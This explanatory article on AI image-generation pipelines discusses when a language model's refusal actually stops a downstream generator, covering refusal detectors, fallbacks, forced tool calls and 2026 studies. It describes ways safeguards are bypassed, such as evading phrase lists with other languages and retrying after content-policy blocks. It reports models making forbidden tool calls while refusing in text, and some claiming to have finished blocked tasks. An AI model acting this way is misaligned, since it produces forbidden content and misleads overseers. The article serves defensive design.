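# Making a language model's refusal stop a downstream image or other generator

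## How a request travels from the language model to the generator

Many products that make images, video or speech from a written request contain at least two AI models. A language model, called the upstream model, reads what the user typed, and a second model, called the generator, produces the picture, clip or recording. Ordinary program code, called the orchestrator, passes data between them and decides which of them to run. Companies train upstream models to decline certain requests, such as those for forged documents or sexual images of real people. But the upstream model declines in text, and the generator is a separate program, so the user may receive both the refusal and the requested content unless the orchestrator stops the generator.

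People were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's products in September 2026, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). By November, OpenAI put the figure at 4 billion, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). At that volume, a fault that affects one image in a million would affect about 4,000 images a week.

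### A request, step by step

Suppose a small online service prints and mails posters that customers describe in a chat window. One customer asks for a realistic driving licence with a false birth date. The service's policy forbids this, because a good picture of a licence can pass for a real one. Another customer asks for a joke licence for her dog, with a paw print for a signature, which the policy allows. The service needs a design that blocks the first request and prints the second. Simply refusing both would also be a fault, because the policy permits the dog's licence. Engineers call refusing a permitted request over-refusal.

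Each message goes first to the orchestrator, which adds the service's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, then sends everything to the upstream model. The upstream model might answer the dog request with a text description of a card with a photograph of a spaniel, and the false birth date request with two sentences explaining that it cannot help. The orchestrator receives both replies as strings of characters, and the refusal isn't marked as one unless someone has set up the system to mark it.

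In many products the upstream model also rewords or expands the request before passing it to the generator, a step known as prompt rewriting. ChatGPT did this with the image model DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the language model GPT-4 talked with the user and then wrote the prompts that went directly to DALL·E 3. OpenAI had tuned the pair to turn vague requests into detailed prompts. Users did not prompt DALL·E 3 directly, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Now add a walrus* (2023).

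ChatGPT also rewrote prompts for safety, removing the names of public figures and making branded objects generic. OpenAI acknowledged that an automatic rewrite can change what a prompt means, and that early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to things that are not human. It also tried having a second language model rewrite the prompt again. This raised the score on an internal test of how well prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines from 64.0 to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the second model (the scores are meaningful only relative to each other). OpenAI launched without this extra step, partly for speed.

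Developers who used DALL·E 3 without going through ChatGPT also had their prompts rewritten. Microsoft, which offered the model through its Azure cloud, gave customers no way to turn the rewriting off and warned that one original prompt might lead to many variants. The response included the new wording in a field named revised_prompt, which is useful for record-keeping but comes late for deciding whether to make the picture.

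The text the generator receives can differ from the text the upstream model judged. In the poster service, "a funny licence for my dog" may become eighty words about a laminated card, an official crest, a portrait photo and a licence number. If the rewrite leaves out the dog, the text also fits the other customer's order.

Next the orchestrator calls the generator by sending it the prompt and waiting for a picture. The gate is the point in the code that allows or blocks this call. Some orchestrators make the call only when the upstream model has sent a structured request for it (a tool call). Others forward whatever text the model returns, so they effectively have no gate.

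A separate image model such as DALL·E 3 receives only a prompt, not the conversation, so its input doesn't include an earlier refusal unless the orchestrator adds it. The picture can also contain things nobody asked for. In a trial of an early version, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests and counted about 3,500 images with public figures, which it put at less than 2.6%. Some of these figures appeared even though no prompt had named them. OpenAI responded by adding refusals, extending its list of blocked names and using a classifier (a small model that sorts inputs into categories) to remove such images after generation.

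Finally, the orchestrator delivers the picture to the user, or in the poster service to the printer. A product can still check the picture at this point. This output check is separate from an input check, which tests what goes into the generator. DALL·E 3 had both kinds of check, along with ChatGPT's refusals, the blocklists and the rewriting. When one of its output classifiers flagged an image as racy, the system re-submitted the prompt with a setting that steered the new image away from such content. One user message could therefore run the generator twice, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention any role for the upstream model in the second run. OpenAI has kept the layered arrangement in later products. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists policy checks before a request reaches the image model, then checks on the model's inputs and on the finished picture.

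### What "the model refused" can mean

People use this phrase for three different events, and the difference decides whether the false licence gets printed.

The upstream language model may respond with refusal text, meaning words that decline the request. In a plain chatbot, this is usually enough protection, because the model writes the refusal in place of the harmful text. With a downstream generator it is not enough, because a separate program makes the image and can still do so after the language model has refused.

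The system may instead produce a decision that code can read, such as an error code or a field containing the word "deny". Such a machine-readable value, which the gate reads in place of refusal text, is called a verdict. A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, includes an example. The developer asked for six images and got none. The service instead returned HTTP status 400, the web's standard code for a bad request, and a message that the safety system had rejected the request. This refusal came from the image service, not a chat model, but it shows the form such a signal can take. A program can branch on this code, but a badly written one may ignore it, or treat it as a temporary error and retry with slightly different words, in which case the decision has no effect.

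A refusal can mean that the language model apologised in the chat window, that a log file recorded "deny", or that the generator did not run. Only the last protects anyone, such as a bar that would have accepted a false licence, because the generator can still produce the image after an apology or a "deny" entry.

Companies use the word "refusal" inconsistently in their own documents. In 2023, OpenAI used it both for cases in which ChatGPT declines to write an image prompt and for what happens after a classifier flags a message. For the image generation built into GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the chat model can "refuse to trigger the image generation process", which is closest to the sense that matters here.

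If the generator runs and an output check withholds the result, the customer still gets no licence, and the outcome for the bar is the same as if the generator had never run. But the service has paid to make the forged image, the image exists at least for a while, and only that one check keeps it from reaching the customer.

Measuring protection therefore requires checking what the generator produced, not just counting refusals. In its tests on public figures, OpenAI measured whether the system refused or modified each prompt, and then, for the prompts the system had not refused, what share of the images still showed a public figure.

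### Rules from an older field

Letting a program act only when somebody has authorised the action is an old problem in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The mechanism denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which to grant it. They argue that a mistake in such a mechanism tends to refuse somebody who should have had access, which that person soon notices, while a mistake in a mechanism that looks for reasons to exclude people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

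The poster service can get this wrong in one line of code. If its gate runs the generator unless the upstream model's reply looks like a refusal, a refusal in unusual wording will let the false licence be printed, and the customer who ordered it will not complain. If the gate runs the generator only on an explicit "allow", an approval in unusual wording will block the dog's licence, but the dog's owner will report the problem to customer service.

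The gate needs a rule for errors, because a verdict can be missing, malformed or late. A gate fails closed if it then blocks the call, and fails open if it lets the call through. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers products whose design makes them fall back after an error to a less secure state than others available. According to the longer text of the entry, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, the usual motive is that designers want the product to "fail functional", which reduces administration and support costs. The poster service's designers would also have a reason to let it fail open, since most customers are honest and a delay annoys all of them. If verdicts arrive too late on a busy Saturday, failing closed holds up the dog's licence along with the false one, while failing open prints both.

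Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of authority before every access to every object, including at times designers tend to forget, such as recovery after a failure and maintenance. Besides the chat window, requests may reach the poster service's generator through an automatic retry after a time-out, a button for "another version", or a page where staff try out new styles. DALL·E 3's re-submission of flagged prompts is a similar path. Requests on all these paths have to pass the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism towards schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An approval for the dog's card must not carry over when the customer writes back, "the same again, but with my own photo, and make it look real".

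Under the principle of separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys held by different people, so that no single accident or deception can open it. A service follows this principle if the generator runs only when the upstream model has requested the run and a separate check has approved it.

The other text is a report to the United States Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for a panel, with Glaser in the chair, that was looking at computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel's main worry was a malicious user with a legitimate account. Its answer was the reference monitor: the notion that something checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

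- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its checks are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because nobody can certify a mechanism without knowing that it works in all cases.

Anderson gives an example of a failure from the Honeywell HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism didn't solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

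In the poster service, a twenty-line gate in the orchestrator is a better candidate for the reference monitor than the upstream model. The customer's text cannot alter the gate's code, a programmer can read that code in a few minutes, and if only the gate has the password to the generator, no call can bypass it. The upstream model reads every request, but its input includes the customer's own words, which makes it hard to call tamper-proof, and no test of a large neural network covers every case.

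The gate's twenty lines of code cannot tell a forged licence from a joke. Anderson's monitor looked up permissions that an outside authority had already set, but the poster service needs a model to judge each request. The gate can therefore guarantee that a "deny" stops the generator, but not that the model returns "deny" when it should.

A system can connect the language model's judgement to the generator in several ways. The simplest is to forward the upstream model's text to the generator whatever it contains. Conditional invocation runs the generator only if the upstream model, or a check on that model, outputs an explicit request to do so. Other designs decide whether to run the generator from a refusal signal that the model's interface returns alongside the text, or from a separate model's verdict. Some of these tie the verdict to the exact prompt and images that the generator will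 receive. A system can also check the generator's inputs and outputs, regardless of the upstream model's output. Some image models contain their own language model, so reading, rewriting and drawing all happen behind one interface.

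## What happens when refusal text is passed on as the prompt

In the weakest design, the orchestrator sends the generator whatever text the upstream model returns. This works as long as that text describes a picture, so a developer who tests it only with ordinary requests may never see it fail.

Suppose the poster service's upstream model answers the customer who wants a false birth date with "I can't create a fake driving licence." The orchestrator has no rule for refusals, so it forwards the sentence to the generator as a prompt. The only thing in that prompt to draw is a fake driving licence. Unless the generator has its own checks, it will draw something, and the service will print and mail the result.

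### What the generator may draw

The customer may get a picture of the refusal text, since current image generators can draw legible lettering. A poster that reads "I can't create a fake driving licence" would be a wasted print, but it would be harmless.

The picture may also be unrelated to the user's request. This is more likely when the refusal contains little that can be drawn, as in "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A user of the video generator LTX-2.5 reported a similar problem in a Hugging Face thread, *Prompt Enhancement Produces Unrelated Generations in LTX-2.5 ComfyUI Workflow*. The user asked for a red sports car on a mountain road at sunrise. When a language model improved the prompt first, the video showed a man and a woman standing outdoors. With that step switched off, the video showed the car and the road. One commenter attributed this to a technical error, not a refusal: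 the language model sometimes returns no text, which leaves the generator with an empty prompt. The user still got a finished video and no error message.

If a system passes on a refusal such as "I can't create a driving licence" as the prompt, an image generator is prone to produce a driving licence. This is because developers train generators on images paired with captions, and captions mostly name what is in the image, so the words "driving licence" nearly always come with a picture of one. A component called the text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that steer the generator as it builds the image. The word "can't" affects those numbers too, but the generator had few training captions from which to learn how to handle it.

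A helpful refusal is therefore riskier in this design than a curt one. "I can't make a realistic driving licence with a birth date of 4 May 2004" tells the customer exactly what the problem is, but it also gives the generator most of the details it needs to make the licence. Some refusals contain no negation, such as "Forging a driving licence is a criminal offence", so even a generator that handled every "not" correctly could still generate an image of a licence from them.

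### Negation in current generators

Two studies from 2026 measured how often generators omit what a prompt tells them to leave out. For *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ in a negation, such as an ambulance on a rural highway and the same highway with no ambulance. They made one image from each prompt, and three automatic image checkers scored how clearly the thing in question appeared, from 0 to 1. A generator's sensitivity to negation is its score under the positive prompt minus its score under the negated one. It is 1 if the generator always draws the thing when asked and never when told not to, and 0 if the negation makes no difference.

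Three generators that anyone can download, tested on about 152,000 pairs each, scored 0.038 (FLUX.2), 0.031 (Qwen-Image-2512) and 0.020 (Stable Diffusion 3.5). On smaller samples, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored 0.090. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the average of the three downloadable generators, but its score was still close to zero.

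These scores make the generators look somewhat worse than they are. Even when the prompt asked for the thing, the checkers gave the open generators' images an average of only about 0.64, so even a generator that omitted every negated thing could not have scored much above that. People's judgements are easier to interpret. Nine annotators, who did not see the prompts, looked at images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 and found the negated thing in 87.3% of those that should have lacked it. They judged only 6.2% of the pairs to be clean successes, with the thing present when requested and absent when negated. However, the annotators often disagreed, and they rated no images from the closed models.

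In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) used slightly different prompts, which negate a property or a relation but keep the object, so "a non-red cup" must still produce a cup. They ran 4,800 prompts through eleven generators, four times each, producing 211,200 images. A program built from object detectors and similar tools scored the images. It agreed with the majority of human annotators a little better than individual annotators agreed with each other.

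Nine of the eleven generators did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. FLUX.2 klein-9B fell from 72.8% correct to 29.0%, while Janus-Pro-7B hardly changed, from 55.2% to 54.8%. Across all the generators, accuracy on colours dropped from 85.0% to 31.3%. The prompts contained up to four statements each, and in 41.5% of all failed statements the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. These figures may overstate how well the generators handle negation, since one that ignores "non-red" will sometimes draw a blue cup by chance.

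A 2024 evaluation of DALL·E 3 and other generators, cited by Gautam and colleagues, had already found that prompts with negation failed most often. A better text encoder does not seem to fix the problem. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator, an encoder trained to handle negation, overall accuracy went from 14.5% to 14.9%, although the two runs also differed in another setting. They point out that encoding "not red" differently from "red" helps only if the generator can act on the difference.

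Neither study used a refusal as a prompt, so neither gives the rate at which refusal text produces the refused thing. The studies' prompts negate something in the scene, whereas "I can't create a fake driving licence" negates the act of creating and describes no scene without a licence that the generator could draw instead. That probably makes the licence more likely to appear. However, a first-person sentence may lead the generator to draw lettering or a person speaking. A developer can measure the rate for a particular product by sending the upstream model's real refusals to the generator in a test environment and checking the pictures.

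### Searching the text for refusals

The usual fix is to check the upstream model's reply before forwarding it and stop if it looks like a refusal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of applications built on language models, lists three ways to detect refusals: searching for typical phrases, running a classifier trained on refusals, or asking another language model to judge. It advises that a product may need its own classifier, trained on its particular model's refusals.

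Phrase lists are popular because they are fast and cost almost nothing to run. The one in *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting language models against malicious retraining, has six entries: "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". The program lowercases the reply and counts it as a refusal if it contains any entry. The researchers use the list to score experiments, where a few errors matter little, but a developer could copy it in minutes into a product, where errors matter more.

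In the poster service, this list would catch "I can't create a fake driving licence" but miss "I'm unable to make this one", "I'd rather not draw a licence that could pass for real", and a refusal in French. It would miss even the first sentence if the upstream model wrote "can’t" with a curly apostrophe and the list had a straight one. It would also block the dog's licence if the upstream model's description included a speech bubble saying "Sorry, officer, I can't drive".

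A longer list fixes some of these errors and causes others. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses about twenty phrases, including "I'm unable", "I apologize" and "I don't". That list would catch the first of the missed refusals above, but it would also flag a prompt for a cat poster captioned "I don't do Mondays". The researchers used the list only as a first step, before people read the replies.

A developer might instead tell the upstream model to refuse in one fixed sentence and search for that sentence. In *sudoLLM* (2025), researchers gave their models such a sentence, but the models produced many variations on it. Searching for words such as "sorry" also failed, because it flagged medical answers that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and went on to give advice. The researchers switched to using a language model to judge whether a response was a refusal.

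A judge can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words or in another language, but it needs a rule for replies that refuse only in part. *sudoLLM* instructs its judge to answer "No", meaning not a refusal, if the reply attempts an answer. Suppose the upstream model writes, "I can't include a false birth date, but here is the rest of the card", followed by eighty words about a crest, a photograph and a licence number. The judge would answer "No", and the orchestrator would forward the whole text. This rule suits a study of whether chatbots answer questions, but the poster service needs a check on whether the text is safe to draw, because a reply can attempt an answer and still be unsafe.

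A judge model that refuses too readily may also decline to judge the text, which *Think Before Refusal* gives as a reason not to rely on a model alone. If the judge returns an apology instead of "Yes" or "No", the gate should treat the verdict as malformed and fail closed, sending nothing to the generator.

Every method has trouble with late refusals, where the upstream model describes a card in detail and only then adds that it should not have done so. A detector that reads only the opening misses the refusal, and an orchestrator that calls the generator before the reply is complete cannot use it. Searching the whole reply raises more false alarms, because a longer text is more likely to contain a listed phrase. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared a phrase search with WildGuard, a refusal classifier, on language models that the researchers had modified. The two methods gave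 nearly the same average refusal rate over the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), but over full replies the phrase search's rate was 8.4 percentage points higher, mainly because of phrases after the hundredth token. Some of the extra refusals may have been real ones that WildGuard missed, and the comparison cannot separate them from false alarms.

### How often the detectors are wrong

Most recent figures compare detectors with each other, not with human judgement. For unmodified models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports a kappa of 0.73 between the phrase search and WildGuard, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models acting as judges had a kappa of 0.82. The choice of detector therefore changes which replies count as refusals, and two detectors that agree can both be wrong.

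*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared a phrase search with the classifier LlamaGuard-3 for detecting refusals on XSTest, a set of questions for measuring over-refusal. For a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, the phrase search found refusals in 0.4% of replies and LlamaGuard-3 in 3.2%, probably because such models don't reliably use the standard refusal phrases. For models with further training, LlamaGuard-3 usually found fewer refusals than the phrase search. A team that changes its upstream model may therefore need to retest its refusal detector.

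Some evidence supports phrase lists. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which three annotators checked a phrase search on XSTest and a similar set, and found it close to their own judgements. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a review of 4,500 replies that found only 4 the keyword detector had wrongly flagged. The questions had no valid answer, and the detector's list included terms such as "undefined" and "no solution". A language model did most of the reviewing, the first author checked uncertain cases, and the researchers later replaced the detector with a method that uses a language model. Neither study measured the share of refusals a detector would miss in a product like the poster service, where customers write in any language and the permitted text is full of slogans and speech bubbles.

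Suppose, using invented numbers, that the poster service receives 100,000 requests a day, the upstream model refuses 2% of them, and the detector misses 3% of the refusals. Of the 2,000 refusals each day, 60 then reach the generator as prompts, or about 22,000 a year. Some will produce lettering or unrelated pictures instead of a forged licence. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of the other 98,000 replies, 980 customers a day with permitted orders will get no poster.

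The 3% miss rate is less reassuring when customers can retry. If misses were independent, a customer who sent the same forbidden order ten times would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one refusal past the detector. In practice, misses cluster. An English phrase list will miss nearly every refusal written in Polish, so a Polish-speaking customer might need only one attempt.

### Falling back to the user's original prompt

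If the orchestrator has a backup prompt, it can discard the refusal text and still run the generator. Some pipelines use a language model only to expand short prompts, and they send the user's original prompt to the generator when that step fails.

Wan 2.2, Alibaba's open video generator, can pass refusal text on as the prompt. Its generation script has an optional step, off by default, in which a language model expands the user's prompt. If this step reports a failure, the script logs "Falling back to original prompt." and makes the video from the user's own words. If the step reports success, the script uses whatever text the model returned.

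The code in Alibaba Wan Team's *prompt extend* reports whether a prompt expansion succeeded without checking the content of the expanded prompt. The expansion can run on Alibaba's online service, DashScope, or on the user's own computer. With DashScope, the code tries up to four times and reports failure if every attempt ends in an error or a status other than "OK". With a local model, it reports success whenever the model finishes.

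| What happens during expansion | What the code reports | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|
| The language model expands the prompt | Success | The expanded prompt |
| The language model declines in words | Success | The refusal text |
| The language model returns an empty text | Success | An empty prompt |
| All four calls to DashScope fail | Failure | The user's original prompt |

The code therefore treats a refusal in words as a success and uses it as the prompt. The fallback is for technical errors such as a lost connection, but the code uses it for every status other than "OK". If the online service rejected a request because of its content and returned an error status, the code would still make the video from the rejected request.

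The Wan project's documentation, *Wan*, recommends prompt expansion for adding detail and improving video quality, not as a safety measure. The fallback makes sense for that purpose, since a plain video is better than none. The instructions to the language model also make written refusals less likely. In *prompt extend*, a copy of the code for the earlier Wan 2.1, they tell the model to rewrite the user's text, even if it is an instruction, and not to reply to it. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* likewise describes an optional rewriting step for the image generator FLUX.2 as a way to get potentially better images.

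Such code is dangerous when a company builds a product on it and relies on the rewriter to refuse bad requests. The problem can be hard to see in the logs, because after a fallback Wan's script still writes a line that begins "Extended prompt:", followed by the user's unchanged words. An engineer who searches only for that line will think the rewriter handled the request. Refusal text that became a prompt is easier to find, because by default the script puts the first 50 characters of the prompt in the video's file name.

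An orchestrator whose rewriter may refuse has to treat refusals and technical errors differently. After a technical error, it can try the rewriter again, or send the original prompt if a separate check has already approved that exact wording. After a refusal, or if it cannot tell which of the two happened, it should send nothing to the generator.

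## Running the generator only when the model calls it

In conditional invocation, the orchestrator runs the generator only when the upstream model explicitly requests it, usually with a tool call. A tool call is separate from the text of the reply and contains a function's name and arguments. Because the orchestrator never uses the reply as a prompt, it does not need to recognise refusals.

Suppose the poster service gives its upstream model a function called draw_poster, whose only argument is a prompt. For the dog's licence, the model returns a call to draw_poster with an eighty-word prompt about a laminated card. For the licence with the false birth date, it returns an apology and no call, so the orchestrator shows the customer the apology and the generator never starts. The generator also stays off if the apology is in Polish or has a curly apostrophe, or if the model returns nothing,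 because there is still no call. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975, with the call as the condition for access.

### The orchestrator's loop

OpenAI describes tool calling as an exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a call, runs its own code with the call's arguments, sends the result back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more calls. For the poster service, the loop could look like this:

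```
repeat at most 3 times:
    reply = ask_upstream_model(conversation, tools = [draw_poster])
    show reply.text to the customer
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        stop
    for each call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name is "draw_poster":
            picture = run_generator(call.prompt)
            show picture to the customer
            add the call and the picture to the conversation
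```

The generator never receives the text of the reply and runs only when the model calls draw_poster. If the model misspells the function's name, nothing happens, so the loop fails closed without a special rule for that error. The drawback is that a poster will occasionally be missing, because the model may describe the spaniel's card at length in the chat without calling draw_poster. The dog's owner will then probably write back and ask where the picture is.

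In this loop, the poster service's own code runs the generator. Several companies also offer hosted image tools, which run on the companies' servers. The developer adds OpenAI's tool to the request, the model decides whether to use it, and the call that comes back already contains the finished picture. xAI's *Image Generation Tool* works in much the same way for its Grok models, as does the tool from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

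A hosted image tool still runs only when the model calls it, but the developer's code doesn't see the finished call until the generator has run, so the developer can't add a check between the two. The service then depends on the provider's checks and can at most withhold the picture. Withholding it may come too late if the service streams pictures as they form, since OpenAI's tool can send up to three unfinished versions before the final one. To add its own check, a service has to define its own function and call the image model itself, as in the loop above.

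### Settings that force a call

The design works only if the model can decline to call the generator. Developers can remove that option with a setting that OpenAI and Anthropic both call tool_choice. The default value, "auto", lets the model decide whether to call a tool. Other values require it to call a particular tool, or at least one of the available tools. For OpenAI's hosted image tool, setting tool_choice to the type "image_generation" forces a call.

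A developer might force the call for an innocent reason, such as the poster service's model repeatedly asking which breed the dog is when the customer just wants a poster. Forcing the call gets that customer a picture, but it also makes the model call the generator for the customer who wants the false birth date.

Forcing a tool call usually also prevents the model from refusing in text. Anthropic explains that its interface writes the beginning of the model's reply so that it has to continue as a tool call, and that the model therefore gives no explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one. AWS's *ToolChoice* (2026), which documents the setting for Amazon's Bedrock service, specifies that a model required to use some tool generates no text. In *New API feature*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's forum, an OpenAI employee wrote that the model returns no message text when the developer forces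 a call, and that it has to pick the most relevant tool even if none really fits.

A model that would have declined can then refuse only through the call's arguments. It might write a prompt for something harmless, such as a blank card. It might also put "I can't create a fake driving licence" in the prompt field, and the generator would receive that refusal as its prompt. Running the generator only when the model calls it was supposed to prevent this failure.

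Some newer models no longer accept the setting that forces a tool call. According to *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that Anthropic has since updated, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts a forced call, but Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject the request with an error. Anthropic lists the same restriction for Mythos 5.1. The reason is probably technical. Anthropic's guide to defining tools describes forced calls as incompatible with thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and Anthropic does not let developers switch thinking off on Fable 5.1. A poster service built on a model that rejects forced calls cannot force one by accident. xAI's page on its image tool describes a setting that limits the tool to creating or to editing pictures, but none that forces the model to use it.

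Developers who need a structured answer every time can require the model to call a function without forcing it to request a picture. In one of Albert's examples, a text-message assistant has two tools, one for sending a message and one for looking up a customer, and must always use one of them. When the user types gibberish, the model sends a message saying that it did not understand. The poster service could likewise offer draw_poster and a second function, decline_order, and require the model to call one of them. The orchestrator would need a rule for replies that call both, and the safe rule is to draw nothing.

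### System prompts that push tool use

For the models that reject forced calls, Albert suggests leaving the setting on "auto" and adding an explicit instruction that names the tool. The model can still decline, but strong wording makes that less likely.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how much such wording matters. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools for handling records in six fields, such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for things that the field's rules forbid. Of the seven kinds of forbidden request, two were plain and five tried to manipulate the model. Including some permitted requests as controls, the experiment produced 17,420 usable runs. It used three versions of the system prompt, which contains the product's standing instructions. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help.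 The safety version also told it to check whether an action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling a tool. The third version added, among other things, "Always call the relevant tools first to gather information before responding".

Five of the six models made more forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call in 73% of runs with the safety version of the prompt, 31% with the neutral version and 16% with the version that encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, from 95% to 80% to 74%. The exception was DeepSeek V3.2, whose share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because it made fewer calls of any kind.

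Some of the differences between models also reflect how readily they use tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A model that rarely calls the generator is safe in this design, but a poster service needs one that calls it for the dog and not for the forged licence.

### Early calls, extra calls and retries

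A language model produces its reply piece by piece, so the call can come before the refusal. If the poster service starts the generator as soon as a call arrives, the generator may have drawn part of the forged licence before the model refuses. Anthropic notes that Claude often comments on what it is doing before it calls a tool, but advises developers not to rely on any particular format.

Waiting for the complete reply helps only if the orchestrator discards the call when a refusal follows it. Some interfaces provide a signal for such refusals. Waiting does not help if the refusal comes one reply later. In the loop above, the model may call draw_poster, receive the finished licence, and only then write that it cannot help with forged documents, by which time the customer has the picture. The orchestrator could hold back every picture until the model has written its final reply, but the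 dog's owner would then wait longer.

One reply can also contain several calls. In Albert's tutorial, the model was forced to call a tool that rates the mood of a tweet, but it also called a calculator in the same turn because the tweet contained a sum. Anthropic's interface has an option that limits the model to a single call. OpenAI introduced a similar option in 2024. Brian, the employee who announced it on the company's forum, explained that models could make several function calls together by default.

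Hosted image tools can be harder to limit. OpenRouter's tool may make several pictures in one request, and xAI's can create a picture and then edit it before the developer's code receives either version. In *How to limit number of images generated by image_generation tool*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked how to get exactly one picture per response. The developer had found no setting for this and had tried an instruction in capital letters.

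For the poster service, extra calls add risk as well as cost. A first call might draw the joke licence, and a second might replace the spaniel with the customer's own photo and the paw print with a real signature. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every access needs its own check therefore applies to each call, including those that only edit an existing picture.

Retries cause a similar problem. When image generation fails in OpenRouter's tool, OpenRouter returns an error to the model, such as its documentation's example, "Generation failed due to content policy". The model can then reword its prompt and call the tool again. In preliminary observations, Cartagena and Teixeira found that some models stopped after a blocked call, while others tried again with different tools or claimed to have finished the task. They did not measure how often each response occurred.

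An orchestrator can avoid this by ending the loop after a block. If the customer should get an explanation, the orchestrator can ask the model for one more reply with tool_choice set to "none", which prevents all tool use in Anthropic's API. The model can then write to the customer but cannot request another picture.

### The argument for relying on the model

Even with all these settings right, the design depends on the model's behaviour. The argument that it keeps forged licences out of the post has two premises:

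1. The upstream model refuses disallowed requests.
2. A model that refuses a request does not call the generator for it.

If the model refuses every request it should, and never calls the generator when it refuses, the loop's code guarantees that the generator never runs on a disallowed request. The first condition sometimes fails because models misjudge requests. The second may also fail, because a language model writes its refusal and its tool call as separate parts of its output, and companies have trained refusals mostly on text. Three studies from 2026 compared models' written refusals with their tool calls, but they all used tools that fetched or changed data, and none used a tool that drew pictures.

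### Refusing and calling in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira's program recorded every forbidden call a model attempted, then checked whether the model's final message in the same run contained a refusal and kept private data out. Under the safety version of the system prompt, models attempted a forbidden call but refused in the text and kept private data out of it in 219 runs, or about 5% of those with forbidden requests. All six models did this. Nearly half of the 219 runs came from the legal scenarios, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" reliably triggered refusals in the text.

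A model that refuses does not always withhold the call. With the safety prompt, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, the share was 7.2% for Claude, 53.2% for GLM-4.7 and 79.3% (211 of 266 refusals) for GPT-5.2.

If the poster service's model refused 2,000 orders a day, as in the invented example above, the two rates under the safety prompt mean it would still call the generator in 20 or 626 of those refusals. In the earlier example, a phrase search missed 60 refusals a day, so conditional invocation doesn't necessarily let fewer through. The two rates come from different tasks and from requests that mostly tried to manipulate the model, so they can't be used to predict how many refusals a real service would miss. They suggest that the choice of model and the system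 prompt matter a great deal.

Some of these cases look less contradictory given the order of events. The researchers scored the final message, which comes after all the calls, so a model could have looked up a patient's file, seen what was in it and then declined to pass it on. They acknowledge that their scores do not distinguish this from a model that refuses while fully intending to act. Withholding a record after looking it up limits the damage, but an image generator has already made the forged licence by the time the model reconsiders.

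Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same combination without any attempts at manipulation. They gave seven smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, a single tool that fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests asked the model to open a given page and use it for a harmful task, and a matching harmless request asked for a summary of the same page. The models called the tool for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and for between 7.8% (Mistral-7B) and 89.9% (Mistral-Nemo-12B) of the harmful ones.

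The model also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the harmful calls, roughly 430 of 1,270. According to Nawal and colleagues, the refusal came after the call, in the same turn. An orchestrator that waits for the turn to end before running the generator could therefore catch these cases, if it can recognise the refusal.

This percentage has a different base from those in *Mind the GAP*. It is the share of harmful calls that came with a refusal, so it doesn't measure how often models that refuse make the call anyway. It does show that an orchestrator would gain little by searching the rest of the reply for a refusal before running the tool. About two-thirds of these models' harmful calls came with no refusal, so even a perfect search would have let them through. In those cases the model had failed to refuse, so the first premise did not hold.

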